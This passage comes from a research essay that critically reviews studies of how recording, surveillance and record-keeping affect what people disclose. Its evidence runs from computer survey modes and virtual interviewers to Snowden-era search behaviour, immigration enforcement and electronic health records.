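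The effect shrank over time, though unevenly. The average was 0.63 in studies published up to 1982, 0.28 in the next four years and 0.44 from 1987 to 1991, and it fell again after that. Weisband and Kiesler had predicted a decline because they expected people to learn the risks of giving personal information to a computer. But the effect was no smaller among students, who presumably knew computers better, than among other adults. Weisband and Kiesler also cite a study in which computer scientists disclosed more than other people. Knowing how computers store information apparently doesn't make people guarded, at least when nothing bad has come of it before. The effect may also have shrunk because computer forms came to look more like ordinary questionnaires.

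*Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes* (Gnambs and Kaspar, 2014) compared computer surveys only with paper ones, using 48 samples and about 125,000 people. Respondents reported sensitive behaviour about 1.2 times as often on a computer. Among American samples, the estimated ratio fell from 1.25 in 1995 to 1.08 in 2000, then rose to 1.19 in 2005, perhaps because researchers had moved to web surveys that people could answer alone. The difference between computer and paper was much larger when people answered alone than in groups, so privacy from bystanders seems to have mattered a good deal. Having a recorded voice read the questions aloud did not increase reporting further.

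Two details limit how far these results apply to conversations about abuse or crime. The ratios for delinquency (1.14) and for victimisation, which included physical and sexual abuse and suicide attempts (1.07), were close enough to 1 that the differences could be due to chance. Gnambs and Kaspar also included only anonymous surveys, because earlier research had indicated that the computer had an advantage only when surveys were anonymous. Patients and chatbot account holders usually aren't anonymous.

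More disclosure may not mean more accurate disclosure, as the judge in the Belfast case observed about the Boston College tapes. *Is Audio Computer-Assisted Self-Interview (ACASI) Useful in Risk Behaviour Assessment* compared computer and face-to-face answers from the same 398 people, recruited for an HIV trial near Mombasa that sought out sex workers. Among the men, 8.9% reported rape on the computer and 3.9% in person. On the computer, 49.3% of the women said they had paid for sex, compared with 5.8% in person, but many had probably misread a question about paying as one about being paid. People also reported the behaviours that qualified them for recruitment less often on the computer, and some may have exaggerated these to the interviewer in order to join.

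*Comparison of the ACASI Mode to Other Survey Modes*, a review of 20 studies in Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, found that people were more likely to report forced sex when interviewed by computer than face to face. Of five comparisons with biological markers, three showed no difference in accuracy, one favoured the computer and one favoured the interviewer. The higher figure for forced sex is therefore plausible but unconfirmed.

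### The same interviewer with and without a human operator

A questionnaire on a screen differs from a human interviewer in many ways. *It's Only a Computer*, a 2014 conference paper by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues from the University of Southern California, isolated one of them, whether people believed that another person was listening. The virtual interviewer was an animated woman on a screen who asked about sleep, mood and similar matters, nodded, and expressed sympathy. The researchers told some participants that artificial intelligence controlled her, and told the others that she was like a puppet and that a colleague in another room could see and hear them. They promised both groups anonymity. Separately, they varied whether a human operator or software really controlled her.

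People who believed the human operator was in control averaged 18.6 on a scale of fear of being judged, compared with 16.5 for those who believed the software was, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. The first group also tended to describe themselves in more flattering terms. Who was really in control made no difference to either score. One participant who had been told about the operators complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

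These scores measure how people felt, and Gratch and colleagues acknowledged that they had no objective measure of disclosure. The team reported on disclosure in a companion article in *Computers in Human Behavior* (Lucas and others, 2014). According to Pacific Standard's *I’d Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?*, people disclosed more honestly and openly when they thought they were speaking only to a computer. The conference paper's analysis left out 85 of the 239 recruits, including everyone who did not believe what the researchers had told them about the operator. Its results therefore apply to people who accept that no human is listening.

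The researchers in this experiment used a camera and microphone with every participant, whatever the participant believed about the operator. They varied the live listener but not the equipment, so their result is evidence about fear of judgement and can't show whether a lasting record would have made people say less.

Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017), in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, came closer to that question with American soldiers, whose answers on an official health form go into their military records. After a year in Afghanistan, 24 National Guard members answered questions about three core symptoms of post-traumatic stress. On average, they reported 0.25 symptoms on the official form, 0.33 on an anonymised version and 0.79 to a virtual interviewer. The researchers filmed the interview but promised to keep the video within the research team.

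So the soldiers disclosed more in a recorded conversation than on an anonymised form that was kept out of their military records. However, they always completed that form before the interview, and the interviewer asked open questions, which invited longer answers than a yes-or-no checklist. When Lucas and colleagues repeated the comparison with 126 serving and former soldiers and identical wording, the averages were 1.21 for the interviewer and 1.05 for the form, a difference that could be due to chance. The small gap between the official and anonymised forms is also weak evidence that military records don't matter, because a sample of 24 people can reveal only a large effect. In an earlier study that Lucas and colleagues cite, soldiers reported two to four times as many mental health symptoms on an anonymous form as the official results showed, although they had volunteered for the anonymous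 version.

### When the human label increased disclosure

*Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment that seems to contradict the one with the virtual interviewer. Gabriella Warren-Smith, Guy Laban and colleagues had 22 adults talk to two identical chatbots in random order. They introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as Sam, a human research assistant. Participants wrote more to Sam, felt they had disclosed more and found the conversation more comforting, yet most suspected that Sam was also a chatbot.

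The two experiments measured different things. Warren-Smith and colleagues counted words, and their chatbots asked about fairly neutral subjects such as work, social life and personal goals. Word count doesn't measure how much sensitive information someone reveals, since three sentences about a job may contain nothing embarrassing and an admission of violence can be as short as "yes, I hit him". A person may put more effort into an answer for a human reader and still leave out whatever would make that reader think badly of them. The answers to D12 were shorter but more emotional, which is slight evidence of this.

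The human's role also differed. Participants were supposedly talking to Sam, whereas in the virtual interviewer experiment the human was a stranger in another room who controlled the interviewer and watched them through it. People may like talking to a human but dislike being watched by one. Gratch and colleagues also excluded participants who doubted what they were told, while most of Warren-Smith's participants doubted it. Laban thinks the introduction was enough to prompt a more social response, even in people who didn't believe it.

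The 2025 result is tentative because the study had 22 participants and short conversations, though Laban had earlier found that people disclose more to a human than to a robot or chatbot at a first meeting. The results may well be compatible. An experiment could test this by varying both the label and the topic, for instance by asking about both hobbies and drug use. Neither team varied how long anyone would keep the conversation or what else they might do with it.

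### Patients on tape

The findings on computer interviews don't predict how patients will behave in a recorded medical visit, where the doctor is still in the room. Most research on how recording affects patients comes from doctors who filmed visits for teaching or gave patients recordings to help them remember what the doctor said.

*Patient-Reported Use of Personalized Video Recordings to Improve Neurosurgical Patient-Provider Communication* (Meeusen and Porter, 2015) summarises a study by Campbell and colleagues that provides the most reassuring figure. In more than 95% of filmed consultations, patients said they did not feel uneasy and had not withheld anything from the doctor for fear of the camera. If these reports are accurate, recording had little effect on most visits.

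But that figure leaves out people who refused to be filmed. Campbell and colleagues also found that 90% of patients agreed to filming for teaching and training. Suppose both results applied to the same 100 patients. Ten would have refused, and up to four or five of the other 90 would have reported unease or withholding. If all ten refusers would also have held back on camera, the share affected would be nearly 15%, about three times the share in the survey of filmed patients. Some refusers might have spoken freely, so this estimate is an upper limit on the effect of leaving them out.

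Refusal can be far more common than that. *Recruitment and Participation of Black Home Health Care Patients* (Spens, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 71 of 246 older patients invited in New York consented to join a study that audio-recorded memory tests and clinicians' visits. Those who took part said they were comfortable with the recording, and 54 of the 55 eligible participants had a clinician's visit recorded. The patients who did not consent were in more pain and took more medicines, so many of them may have been too ill to want to join a study. Even so, the participants' comfort is weak evidence of how the other 175 felt about being recorded.

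Campbell's study also relied on patients to judge their own candour. A patient who had kept quiet about drinking because of the camera would have had to admit to the researchers that there was something to hide. Patients who became more guarded without noticing would have sincerely said they withheld nothing. And if only eight in every 100 patients had something sensitive to discuss, and half of them held it back, 96% could still truthfully say they had withheld nothing.

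Meeusen and Porter's own survey has similar problems. They offered neurosurgery patients a video of the visit to watch at home, and none of the 333 who answered the survey commented that the camera had stopped them from discussing something, but none of the 15 questions was about this. Only 39% of the patients who received the survey answered it, and all of them had chosen to be filmed. Someone with a spinal tumour may also have less to hide from a surgeon than someone with an addiction has to hide from a family doctor.

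Pringle and colleagues analysed 339 filmed consultations instead of relying on self-reports. In half of them, the doctor did not know about the recording. According to Meeusen and Porter, 26 of 27 common activities took about the same time whether or not the doctor knew, but doctors who knew spent longer exploring the patient's problems. The study compared consultations by what the doctors knew, not what the patients knew. Still, it raises the possibility that recording helps disclosure indirectly, by making doctors ask more.

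Karlsen, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Video recording as a data collection method in vulnerable populations*, describe a filmed hospital visit by a patient with advanced cancer. When the doctor briefly left the room, the patient and his wife began talking quietly. She then looked towards the camera and signalled to him to hush, and they stopped talking. A questionnaire would probably have missed this, because the couple could have truthfully answered that they had withheld nothing from the doctor, who wasn't there. But they might have been working out what to ask when the doctor came back, and Karlsen and colleagues note that the interruption may have affected the patient's care.

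One incident can't show how often this happens. Karlsen and colleagues report that studies so far have not found that filming significantly harms patients, and families in another of their studies said they soon forgot about the cameras. Some researchers discard a patient's first recording to allow time for this. The wife, too, may have forgotten the camera until she looked at it. Forgetting probably restores some candour, but it also means that people say things they would have preferred not to have recorded.

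### A few viewers and a stated purpose

Patients in these studies usually knew what the recording was for. Teaching tapes were for trainees, research tapes were for researchers, and Meeusen and Porter's patients controlled access to their own copies, which 69% of them showed to a relative. The purpose may affect what patients say. In a study of cancer consultations by Ford and colleagues, more patients asked the doctor to clarify things when they knew the visit would be taped.

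None of these studies compared what patients disclosed about drugs, abuse or crime with and without a recorder, or tested recordings that an outside company receives, keeps indefinitely or uses to build a product. Patients who don't mind a few trainees watching may feel differently if nobody can tell them who else will see the recording or how it will be used. The 95% figure is therefore evidence only about patients who had agreed to be filmed for a known audience.

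## Surveillance revelations and shared police data since 2013

On 6 June 2013 *The Guardian* began to publish documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). They described PRISM, a programme that appeared to give the agency access to users' data at Google, Microsoft, Facebook and other companies. Unlike patients who let a doctor film them, these users had never agreed to be watched. The surveillance was years old, but most internet users learned of it within the same few days, so researchers could compare what they looked up before and after.

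A few months before the Snowden leaks, the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to NSA surveillance in *Clapper v. Amnesty International*. It treated the costs plaintiffs had incurred because they feared surveillance as a "self-inflicted" injury. Anyone who wanted to argue otherwise needed evidence that people had changed their behaviour.

### Forty-eight Wikipedia articles

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, looked for that evidence in Wikipedia's traffic. He studied the 48 English-language articles that matched the terrorism keywords on the US Department of Homeland Security's list for monitoring social media. These included "car bomb", "dirty bomb" and "Taliban", but also "Nigeria" and "pirates". The articles drew 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Penney also asked 415 people to rate each topic from 1 to 5. They thought reading about the topics was unlikely to get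 them into trouble with the government (1.95 on average), but they were somewhat more inclined to avoid the topics if they knew the government was monitoring (2.62).

Average monthly views fell 19%, from 2.78 million before the revelations to 2.25 million afterwards. But comparing averages can mislead because it ignores trends. If views of some articles rose from 100,000 to 120,000 a month, dropped back to 100,000 when the news broke and then rose to 120,000 again, the two averages would be identical, although people clearly reacted. If views had already been falling for years, the second average would be lower even if nobody had heard of Snowden.

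Penney therefore used an interrupted time series, which fits one straight line to the months before an event and another to the months after it:

views = β₀ + β₁ × month + β₂ × after + β₃ × months since the event + error

Here β₀ is the starting level and β₁ is the monthly growth before the event. "After" is 0 until the event and 1 from then on, so β₂ is the change in level, the gap between where the second line starts and where the first line would have been. β₃ is the change in slope, or the change in monthly growth. If a scare wears off, β₂ is negative and β₃ is positive. If β₂ is negative and β₃ is close to zero, the loss lasts but stays about the same size. If both are negative, the loss grows.

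With all 48 articles, monthly views immediately dropped by 995,000, about a third of the total for May 2013, and the trend did not clearly change. But two months of traffic to the article on Hamas distorted the trend lines. It drew 930,000 views in November 2012 and 1.2 million in July 2014, when Hamas and Israel were fighting in Gaza, compared with an average of 72,000 in other months. Without that article, the immediate drop was 694,000 views (24%), and the trend went from a gain of 41,000 views a month to a loss of 26,000. Leaving the article out is reasonable, but although the immediate drop appears either way, the evidence for a growing loss depends on that choice.

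The growing loss is also suspiciously large. Penney's fitted lines imply that by August 2014 the 47 articles had about 45% fewer views than they would have had if the earlier growth had continued, but there is no reason to assume it would have. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably sent many readers to articles about terrorism shortly before the leaks, which would have made the pre-leak line steeper and made a return to normal look like a chilling effect.

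### The choice of comparison articles

Traffic to English Wikipedia as a whole also dropped by 15% that June, so surveillance could account for about 10 points of the fall. To strengthen the case, Penney narrowed his group to the 30 articles that raters found most sensitive and compared them with three other groups. The sensitive articles immediately lost 26% of their views. Articles about infrastructure, such as bridges and airports, lost 2%, and 26 of the site's most popular articles showed no clear change.

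The third group, articles about domestic security, is harder to interpret. After Penney removed two articles with extreme months, the rest lost about 19%. He calls this drop not statistically significant, but his results table lists a p-value of 0.010, which is significant by the usual standard. When he corrected for the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble each other, the loss shrank to 7%, compared with 25% for the sensitive articles.

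Penney tested each group of articles separately but did not test that 18-point gap between them. His published standard errors imply a margin of roughly 24 points either way, if the errors in the two groups are independent. The 24-point gap between the sensitive articles and those on infrastructure is better supported, with a margin of about 20 points. The security articles were also an awkward choice because they include "Central Intelligence Agency" and "Espionage". People worried about surveillance might avoid these pages too, and people following the Snowden story might seek them out.

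So views of sensitive articles probably did fall immediately by more than the general decline, though how much more is uncertain. Penney acknowledges that he could not tell which countries the readers were in or whether they read about the same subjects elsewhere.

### Security terms and embarrassing terms on Google

Whether people also avoided merely private topics matters more for disclosure about health or abuse. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2015) examined this with weekly Google data for 2013 on 282 search terms in 11 countries. The terms came from the Homeland Security list, Google's most popular searches and a group of people asked for embarrassing examples. Nearly 6,000 online raters each judged several things about one term, including how likely it was to get the searcher into trouble with the US government or with a friend.

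Searches for terms with an above-average risk of trouble with the government fell by roughly 10% after the revelations. Searches for terms that might cause trouble with a friend fell by less, and only outside the United States. Among Americans, the estimated change in these searches was close to zero after controlling for the risk of trouble with the government.

There is less evidence on health terms. A summary by Tucker, published in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (Wittes, 2014), gives "eating disorder" as an example of the searches that fell abroad. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, lists "abortion" and "herpes" among the personal terms that did not show the drop in American searches. These examples of embarrassing searches are not an estimate for health searches as a whole.

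Some of Marthews and Tucker's other results seem to point the other way. American searches fell for terms that raters thought could cause trouble with family or an employer, and for terms they would want to delete from their search history. But each calculation used only one rating, and the ratings overlap. A search for "marijuana legalization" could embarrass someone in front of their parents and also interest the police. The fall in "family trouble" searches may therefore come largely from terms that also seemed likely to cause trouble with the government.

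A change in Google's policy seems to have affected health searches more than the surveillance revelations did. In March 2012 the company began combining each user's data across its services. For a month or two afterwards, searches on sensitive topics fell by 3–7% relative to popular, harmless ones, with health searches falling most. Perhaps people avoid different topics depending on who they think is watching. They may not expect an intelligence agency to care about herpes, but they can imagine an advertiser or someone who shares their computer finding out.

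Marthews and Tucker tested several alternative explanations for the drop in sensitive searches after the Snowden leaks. They found no similar change around the same date in 2012, so the drop was not seasonal. The American drop in government-sensitive searches also appeared when they compared only the five weeks before and after the leaks, and it remained after they controlled for the number of news stories. Few people had switched to more private search engines. DuckDuckGo, the best known, had only 0.4% of Google's traffic at the end of 2013.

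But the effect was modest. *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (StatsChat, 2014), a post on a statistics blog, called a claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration" of a small but definite change. Self-reports also suggest a modest effect. In a Pew survey quoted in *Survey of Americans' Privacy Habits Post-Snowden* (Schneier, 2015), 13% of respondents said they had avoided certain terms in online communications, and 14% said they spoke more in person instead of online or by phone.

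### Fading attention, and what reading can show about confiding

Public interest in surveillance faded within weeks of the Snowden leaks. *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (Preibusch, 2015) tracked web use in the United States from May 2013 to January 2014. Views of Wikipedia's article on surveillance rose by 75% after the leaks but were back to normal by the fifth week, and views of its article on privacy were back to normal by the second. At their peaks, searches for "Snowden" and "NSA" each made up about 0.4% of Bing searches, while searches for the newborn Prince George exceeded 2%. The news media kept covering surveillance throughout the period.

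This makes it harder to believe that a chilling effect kept growing for more than a year, as Penney's slope would suggest. It doesn't rule out a lasting effect, because Preibusch measured interest in privacy, not avoidance of risky subjects, and people can remember that searches are visible after they stop reading about the NSA. Marthews and Tucker's data stop at the end of 2013 and Penney's in August 2014, so neither study can show whether people later went back to their old habits.

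A further objection is that reading about a topic is different from confiding in someone. A person who skips the article on dirty bombs loses little, because the subject probably has nothing to do with them. Telling a therapist or a chatbot about a violent partner reveals far more, so people have more to fear from a record, but they also expect help and may accept the risk to get it. A 10% fall in page views is weak evidence of whether that fear would outweigh the wish for help. Searches come somewhat closer to disclosure, since people often type in their own symptoms and troubles.

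### Fear of punishment or pressure to conform

Researchers have two main explanations for why people hold back under surveillance. Frederick Schauer, a legal scholar who set out an early version of the theory in 1978, emphasised fear of punishment when people are unsure what the law allows. Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar, puts more weight on other consequences of exposure, such as embarrassment or an official label of "deviant", and on the conformity that widespread surveillance encourages.

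Penney thinks his results fit Solove's account better, because he knew of no evidence that anyone had faced prosecution for reading Wikipedia and his raters did not expect trouble. This argument is weaker than it looks, because skipping an encyclopedia article is so easy that even a very small fear of ending up on a watch list would put a reader off. Marthews and Tucker's American results also look more like a response to one particular threat, since a general pressure to conform should have reduced embarrassing searches too.

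The communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff tested conformity more directly in an experiment published in 2016. She showed 255 American adults an invented Facebook post about US airstrikes against Islamic State and asked whether they would comment on it, share it, like it or write a post of their own. About half had first read, three times, that the NSA monitors individual citizens online. On average, this reminder did not make people less willing to speak, but its effect depended on their other views. According to Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds*, participants who supported or tolerated surveillance became more willing to speak when they thought most Americans agreed with them and less willing when they thought they were in the minority.

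Conformity would explain that pattern better than fear of punishment would, since supporters of surveillance presumably feel they have less to fear from it. But a result that depends on three variables is easy to find by chance in a sample of 255. Half the participants had also read the reminder before Stoycheff asked whether surveillance was justified, which may have changed their answers. And she measured what people said they would do about a political opinion, which is quite different from admitting to a drug habit.

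In a later survey, published in 2017, Penney asked American internet users how they would react to a personal legal notice, surveillance by the government or by companies, and a law against online bullying. Legal notices and government surveillance consistently deterred people most. Women and younger people were more likely to hold back, and some respondents expected to become more careful even if only a friend received a notice. The scenarios were hypothetical, so the answers again show only what people said they would do. Still, the strong response to a personal notice suggests that people are more guarded when a threat is aimed at them. Similarly, Marthews and Tucker (2017) argue in *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* that a police car by the road may make a driver panic, whereas mass data collection is a much weaker sign that the government is interested in anyone in particular.

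Both explanations may be right, but for different people. In a clinic or a chatbot conversation, fear of punishment should mainly silence people with something illegal to disclose, while pressure to conform would make even people with nothing to hide say blander things.

### Crime victims and immigration enforcement

A call to the police after a crime is much closer to a sensitive disclosure than a search or a page view is. From 2008 the US government introduced Secure Communities county by county. Under this programme, the fingerprints local police took from people they arrested also went to federal immigration authorities, who could then seek to deport them. The programme did not forward victims' names, but a victim might still have worried that a call would bring officers to a home where a relative had no legal status, or lead to a partner's deportation when the victim only wanted the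 violence to stop.

Police records alone cannot show whether victims became less willing to call, because recorded crime, like μp in the first section, is a product of two quantities, the number of crimes and the share that victims report. Felipe Gonçalves, Elisa Jácome and Emily Weisburst therefore used the National Crime Victimization Survey, which asks people about crimes they have suffered and whether the police heard about each one. They explain in a research brief for the Cato Institute (2024) that they studied Hispanic citizens as well as noncitizens because 90% of the people the government deports are Hispanic and because citizens may fear for a relative or neighbour.

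After the programme reached a county, Hispanic victims were 30% less likely to report a crime, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Increased Immigration Enforcement and the Public Safety of Hispanics*. Crimes against Hispanic people rose by 16%, or 1.3 million additional crimes over two years, mostly property crimes. A 2026 version, *Community Engagement and Public Safety*, concludes that the fall in reporting caused the rise in crime. Presumably offenders took more risks once their victims were less likely to call the police.

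The 2026 version also states that the number of reported crimes did not change, because the rise in crime and the fall in the reporting rate offset each other. The earlier figures do not quite produce that result. If Hispanic residents of a county suffered 100 crimes before the programme and reported 40, they would afterwards suffer 116 and report 28% of them, or about 32, so reports would fall by about a fifth. The newer estimates may differ, or a change of that size may be too small to detect in the survey. Either way, the police would have seen at most a modest fall in reports while crime was rising.

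Thomas Miles and Adam Cox compared police-recorded crime across counties as Secure Communities spread and reported in 2014 that the programme had made no meaningful difference to the crime rate. Their result counts against the government's claim that the programme would reduce crime, but it is not evidence that victims kept calling the police, since a rise in crime and a fall in reporting can offset each other in police records.

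Other comparisons of counties and periods support the finding on reporting. From 2016 to 2017, when federal enforcement became more aggressive, recorded crime fell in counties with larger Hispanic populations and in those where local police cooperated more with immigration authorities. According to the victim survey, this was because fewer crimes were reported, not because fewer occurred. *Federal-local immigration enforcement policies designed to reduce crime found to raise victimization* (2023) describes research at Penn State and the University of Maryland that used the same survey. It found that Latinos' risk of violent victimisation rose under Secure Communities and under agreements that let local officers enforce immigration law themselves. That is consistent with the rise in crime that Gonçalves and colleagues found, but it doesn't separately test whether victims reported less.

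In 2015 the government replaced Secure Communities with a programme that concentrated on people convicted of serious crimes. Jácome explains in *The Effect of Immigration Enforcement on Crime Reporting* that this made calling the police less risky for unauthorised immigrants who had committed no crime, without easing enforcement against serious offenders. In Dallas, where police recorded the ethnicity of people who reported crimes, reports from Hispanic residents rose after the change. More reports could also mean more crime, but the timing fits the idea that some victims had kept quiet out of fear and started to call again when the danger seemed smaller.

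The victim survey may also miss crimes, because its interviewers work for the US Census Bureau, and somebody too frightened to call the police may not want to tell a federal employee about a crime either. If such people refused to take part or denied being victims, the true fall in reporting would probably be larger than the estimated 30%, and the true rise in crime would probably be larger than estimated too. Gonçalves and colleagues' estimate also averages over all Hispanic victims, including many who had no reason to fear deportation for themselves or anyone close to them. The effect on those at real risk is likely to be well above the average, as with the therapy patients who had something reportable to disclose.

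## What patients keep out of electronic health records, and the cost to care

An electronic health record is a patient's medical file on a computer system, usually containing the clinician's notes, diagnoses, prescriptions and test results. Clinicians elsewhere can often open it, and in a growing number of countries patients can read it at home. What a patient tells one doctor can therefore reach people the patient has never met, much as fingerprints taken by local police reached immigration officers under Secure Communities. Researchers have used several large American surveys to study whether this makes patients say less.

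### How many people blame the record

In a postal survey by the US National Cancer Institute, 12.3% of 3,959 adults said they had at some time kept information from a clinician because they were concerned about the privacy or security of their medical record. *Concern about security and privacy, and perceived control over collection and use* (Agaku, Adisa and colleagues, 2013) reports this figure, the most widely used one, from answers given in 2011 and 2012. Earlier surveys found similar behaviour in 15% of people in 1999 and 13% in 2005.

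The figure depends heavily on how researchers ask. In the 2014 round of the postal survey, about 15% said yes (Walker, Johnson and colleagues, 2017, *Trust Me, I'm a Doctor*). In a telephone survey for the US health department that year, which used almost the same wording, 5% did (Patel, Hughes and colleagues, 2016, *Trends in Individuals' Perceptions regarding Privacy and Security of Medical Records*). Part of the gap may come from who was in each sample, since Walker and colleagues counted only people who had recently seen a clinician and had answered every relevant question. Based on the computer-interview experiments, we would also expect a lower figure by telephone, because people admit less to an interviewer than to a form.

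More recent figures are lower. A government summary, *Individuals' Perceptions of the Privacy and Security of Medical Records* (2021), puts the share at under 10%. *Association between patient-provider communication and withholding information due to privacy concerns* (Ajayi, Olowolaju and colleagues, 2023) reports that the share among women in the postal survey fell from 13.4% in 2011 to 8.3% in 2018.

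This fall is odd because the question asks whether people have *ever* withheld something, and a true "yes" can't later become a "no". Even if one woman in eight was new to the adult population by 2018 and none of them had withheld anything, the share would have fallen only to about 11.7%. Either some women forgot, or different kinds of women answered, or the answers partly reflect how worried people feel at the time. Whatever the reason, there is no sign that withholding became more common as electronic records replaced paper.

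### Paper and electronic records compared

A more direct test is to compare patients whose doctors use electronic records with patients whose doctors don't. In the telephone survey, 5% of patients whose doctors used electronic records had withheld something in 2014, compared with 3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Campos-Castillo and Anthony (2015), in *The double-edged sword of electronic health records*, at first found no difference in the 2012 postal survey. But when they compared patients who rated their care similarly, those whose doctors used electronic records were more likely to have withheld information.

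An invented example shows how this can hide a difference. Suppose that 70% of patients with electronic records rate their care as excellent, compared with 50% of patients with paper records. Among patients who rate their care as excellent, 9% of those with electronic records withhold something, compared with 7% of those with paper records. Among the rest, the figures are 19% and 17%. Withholding is therefore two percentage points more common with electronic records, whether or not patients rate their care as excellent. Yet the overall share is 12% in both groups, because more of the patients with electronic records rate their care as excellent, and patients who do so withhold less.

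This adjustment corrects a distortion if better doctors happened to buy computers earlier. But if electronic records themselves improve care, and better care makes patients more open, the adjustment removes a real benefit of the records. The unadjusted result, which showed no difference, is then the better estimate of what happens when a clinic switches from paper.

Later results give little support to a link between electronic records and patients withholding information. Walker and colleagues took account of quality ratings and found no clear association in either 2011 or 2014. Their estimates were imprecise, though, partly because by 2014 about 95% of patients said their doctor used electronic records, which left few people to compare them with. They also adjusted for patients' worries about privacy. If electronic records deter disclosure, they presumably do so by causing such worries,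 so the adjustment could have hidden an effect. That could explain why their results differ from Campos-Castillo and Anthony's. However, *The Role of Health Care Experience and Consumer Information Efficacy*, an analysis of the 2011–12 survey, also included quality ratings and found no link.

None of these comparisons gives a causal estimate. Nobody assigned record systems at random, and a patient who withheld something in 1995 would count as withholding even if the doctor first bought a computer in 2010. Campos-Castillo made the same point about causation in an interview, *Do Electronic Records Cause Patients To Withhold Information From Their Doctors?*

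Agaku and colleagues' best-known correlation is even weaker evidence. People who worried that strangers might see their faxed records had about four times the odds of having withheld information, after adjustment for other characteristics. But the survey counted people as withholding only if they had done so *because* of concern about their records, so a strong correlation with concern is almost built in. It shows that people answered consistently, but it is little evidence of how much worry changes behaviour.

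Withholding is more consistently associated with quality of care. In *The Role of Health Care Experience and Consumer Information Efficacy*, the estimated chance of having withheld something was 24% for people who rated their care as fair or poor and 8% for those who rated it as excellent. Ajayi and colleagues found that women who reported better communication with clinicians were less likely to withhold. Causation could run in either direction, since patients who trust their doctor may speak more freely, but withholding information may also lead to worse care and lower ratings.

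### Fear of judgement and fear of the record

Surveys that ask only about privacy miss patients who withhold information for other reasons. Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, asked two online samples whether they had ever avoided telling a clinician any of seven fairly ordinary things, such as having a poor diet or disagreeing with the clinician's advice. In the first sample, 81% of 2,011 adults (average age 36) had done so, compared with 61% of 2,499 people aged 50 or over in the second.

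Respondents could tick as many reasons as they liked. On everyday matters, they cited not wanting to be lectured or judged roughly twice as often as not wanting the information in their medical record. The rates were 82% and 35% of omissions in the first sample, and 64% and 31% in the second.

The record is a more common reason for withholding information when the subject is dangerous. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* (Levy, Scherer and colleagues, 2019) separately analysed the same respondents' answers about depression, suicidal thoughts, abuse and sexual assault. Among people who had experienced abuse, 42% in each sample had at some time avoided telling a clinician about it. For suicidal thoughts, the figures were 38% and 37%. Across all four subjects, respondents cited the record for 57% of omissions in the younger sample and 53% in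 the older one. Among the older respondents, fear of judgement was equally common (53%) and embarrassment was more common (71%).

If people who withheld abuse cited the record about as often as people who withheld any of the four subjects, then 22% to 24% of abuse survivors in these samples had once kept quiet at least partly because of the record. That is well above the 12% in the postal survey, but the share who would have spoken if nobody had kept a record may be lower. Most people who cited the record probably also cited embarrassment or judgement, and either might have been enough to keep them quiet.

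Levy and colleagues accept that people may have worked out their reasons for withholding information only afterwards. The answer "I didn't want this in my medical record" also doesn't show whether the patient was worried about an insurer, a husband or the next doctor reading it. The survey asked whether people had ever withheld information, so somebody who hid an abusive relationship from one doctor and told another a week later would count. In a commentary reported in AJMC's *Most Patients Have Held Back the Truth From Doctors, JAMA Results Show*, Elstein argues that this wording may overstate the problem. He suggested letting patients disclose through an impersonal questionnaire, which might ease their fear of being judged but wouldn't address their concerns about the record.

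### When patients and their families can read the notes

Many health systems now let patients read their clinicians' notes online. Patients might say less if a partner could open the notes with a shared password, but most of the evidence is about what clinicians write. Clinicians have often been sceptical about giving patients this access, according to *Impact of Patient Online Record Access on Documentation*, a 2025 review.

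Some clinicians write more vaguely to protect the patient. In interviews for *Changes in Documentation After Implementing Open Notes in Mental Health Care* (2025), six staff members, more than half of those interviewed, mentioned "secret readers" such as relatives, who might see the notes whether or not the patient wanted them to. Some omitted violence or abuse from their notes altogether. In these cases the patient has disclosed the abuse, but an emergency doctor who opens the file a year later won't learn of it. Researchers also can't measure what patients disclosed simply by counting what appears in the notes.

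Patients sometimes ask clinicians to leave a diagnosis out of the record. One clinician interviewed for *What’s the best way to document information concerning psychiatric patients?* described young people with schizophrenia who asked to have "depression" or "anxiety disorder" recorded instead, because they expected to apply for jobs or university places. They trusted the clinician but worried about who might read the file later. Most of the staff in that study preferred to record the real diagnosis and persuade the patient to accept it, because an accurate record helps other doctors.

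Others avoid the record completely. When Australia enrolled everyone who didn't opt out in a national system called My Health Record, an advocate for people who inject drugs advised them to withdraw. *Engaging Stigmatised Communities in Australia with Digital Health Systems* reports that the advocate called this a painful decision, because such a record would suit these patients very well in a world without stigma.

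### Reproductive health after *Dobbs*

In June 2022 the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, and many states banned or severely restricted it. A note about a miscarriage or an abortion could now interest a prosecutor, and electronic records often follow patients across state lines. The federal privacy rule lets clinics give records to law enforcement in some circumstances. The government added protection for reproductive care in 2024, but a court overturned it, according to *Reproductive Health and Data Privacy After Roe*, a brief from the National Partnership, an advocacy group.

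This is the kind of sudden, real change in risk that made the Maryland reporting law informative, but nobody seems to have counted patients' disclosures before and after it. The nearest evidence is a survey of family medicine staff from early 2023, which included 974 people who saw patients. *Impact of State Abortion Policies on Family Medicine Practice and Training* (Roper, Robbins and colleagues, 2024) reports that clinicians in states with restrictive laws more often said they now trusted patients' accounts of their reproductive history less. But clinicians gave similar answers about whether patients trusted them less, whatever their state's laws.

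These are correlations between state laws and clinicians' impressions, and clinicians can easily miss it when a patient hides something, such as a past pregnancy. Clinics did take the danger seriously, and staff quoted in *Family Planning Clinicians Say Dobbs Decision Affected Their Work* were looking for ways to stop records from being used against patients who had travelled for care.

Worse health outcomes in states with abortion bans would not prove that withholding information harms patients either, because doctors' own caution could harm patients who had told them everything. Doctors in those states can face prison for performing an illegal abortion, and *US Obstetrician-Gynecologists' Perceived Impacts of Post–Dobbs v Jackson State Abortion Bans* cites early evidence that the bans lowered standards of care.

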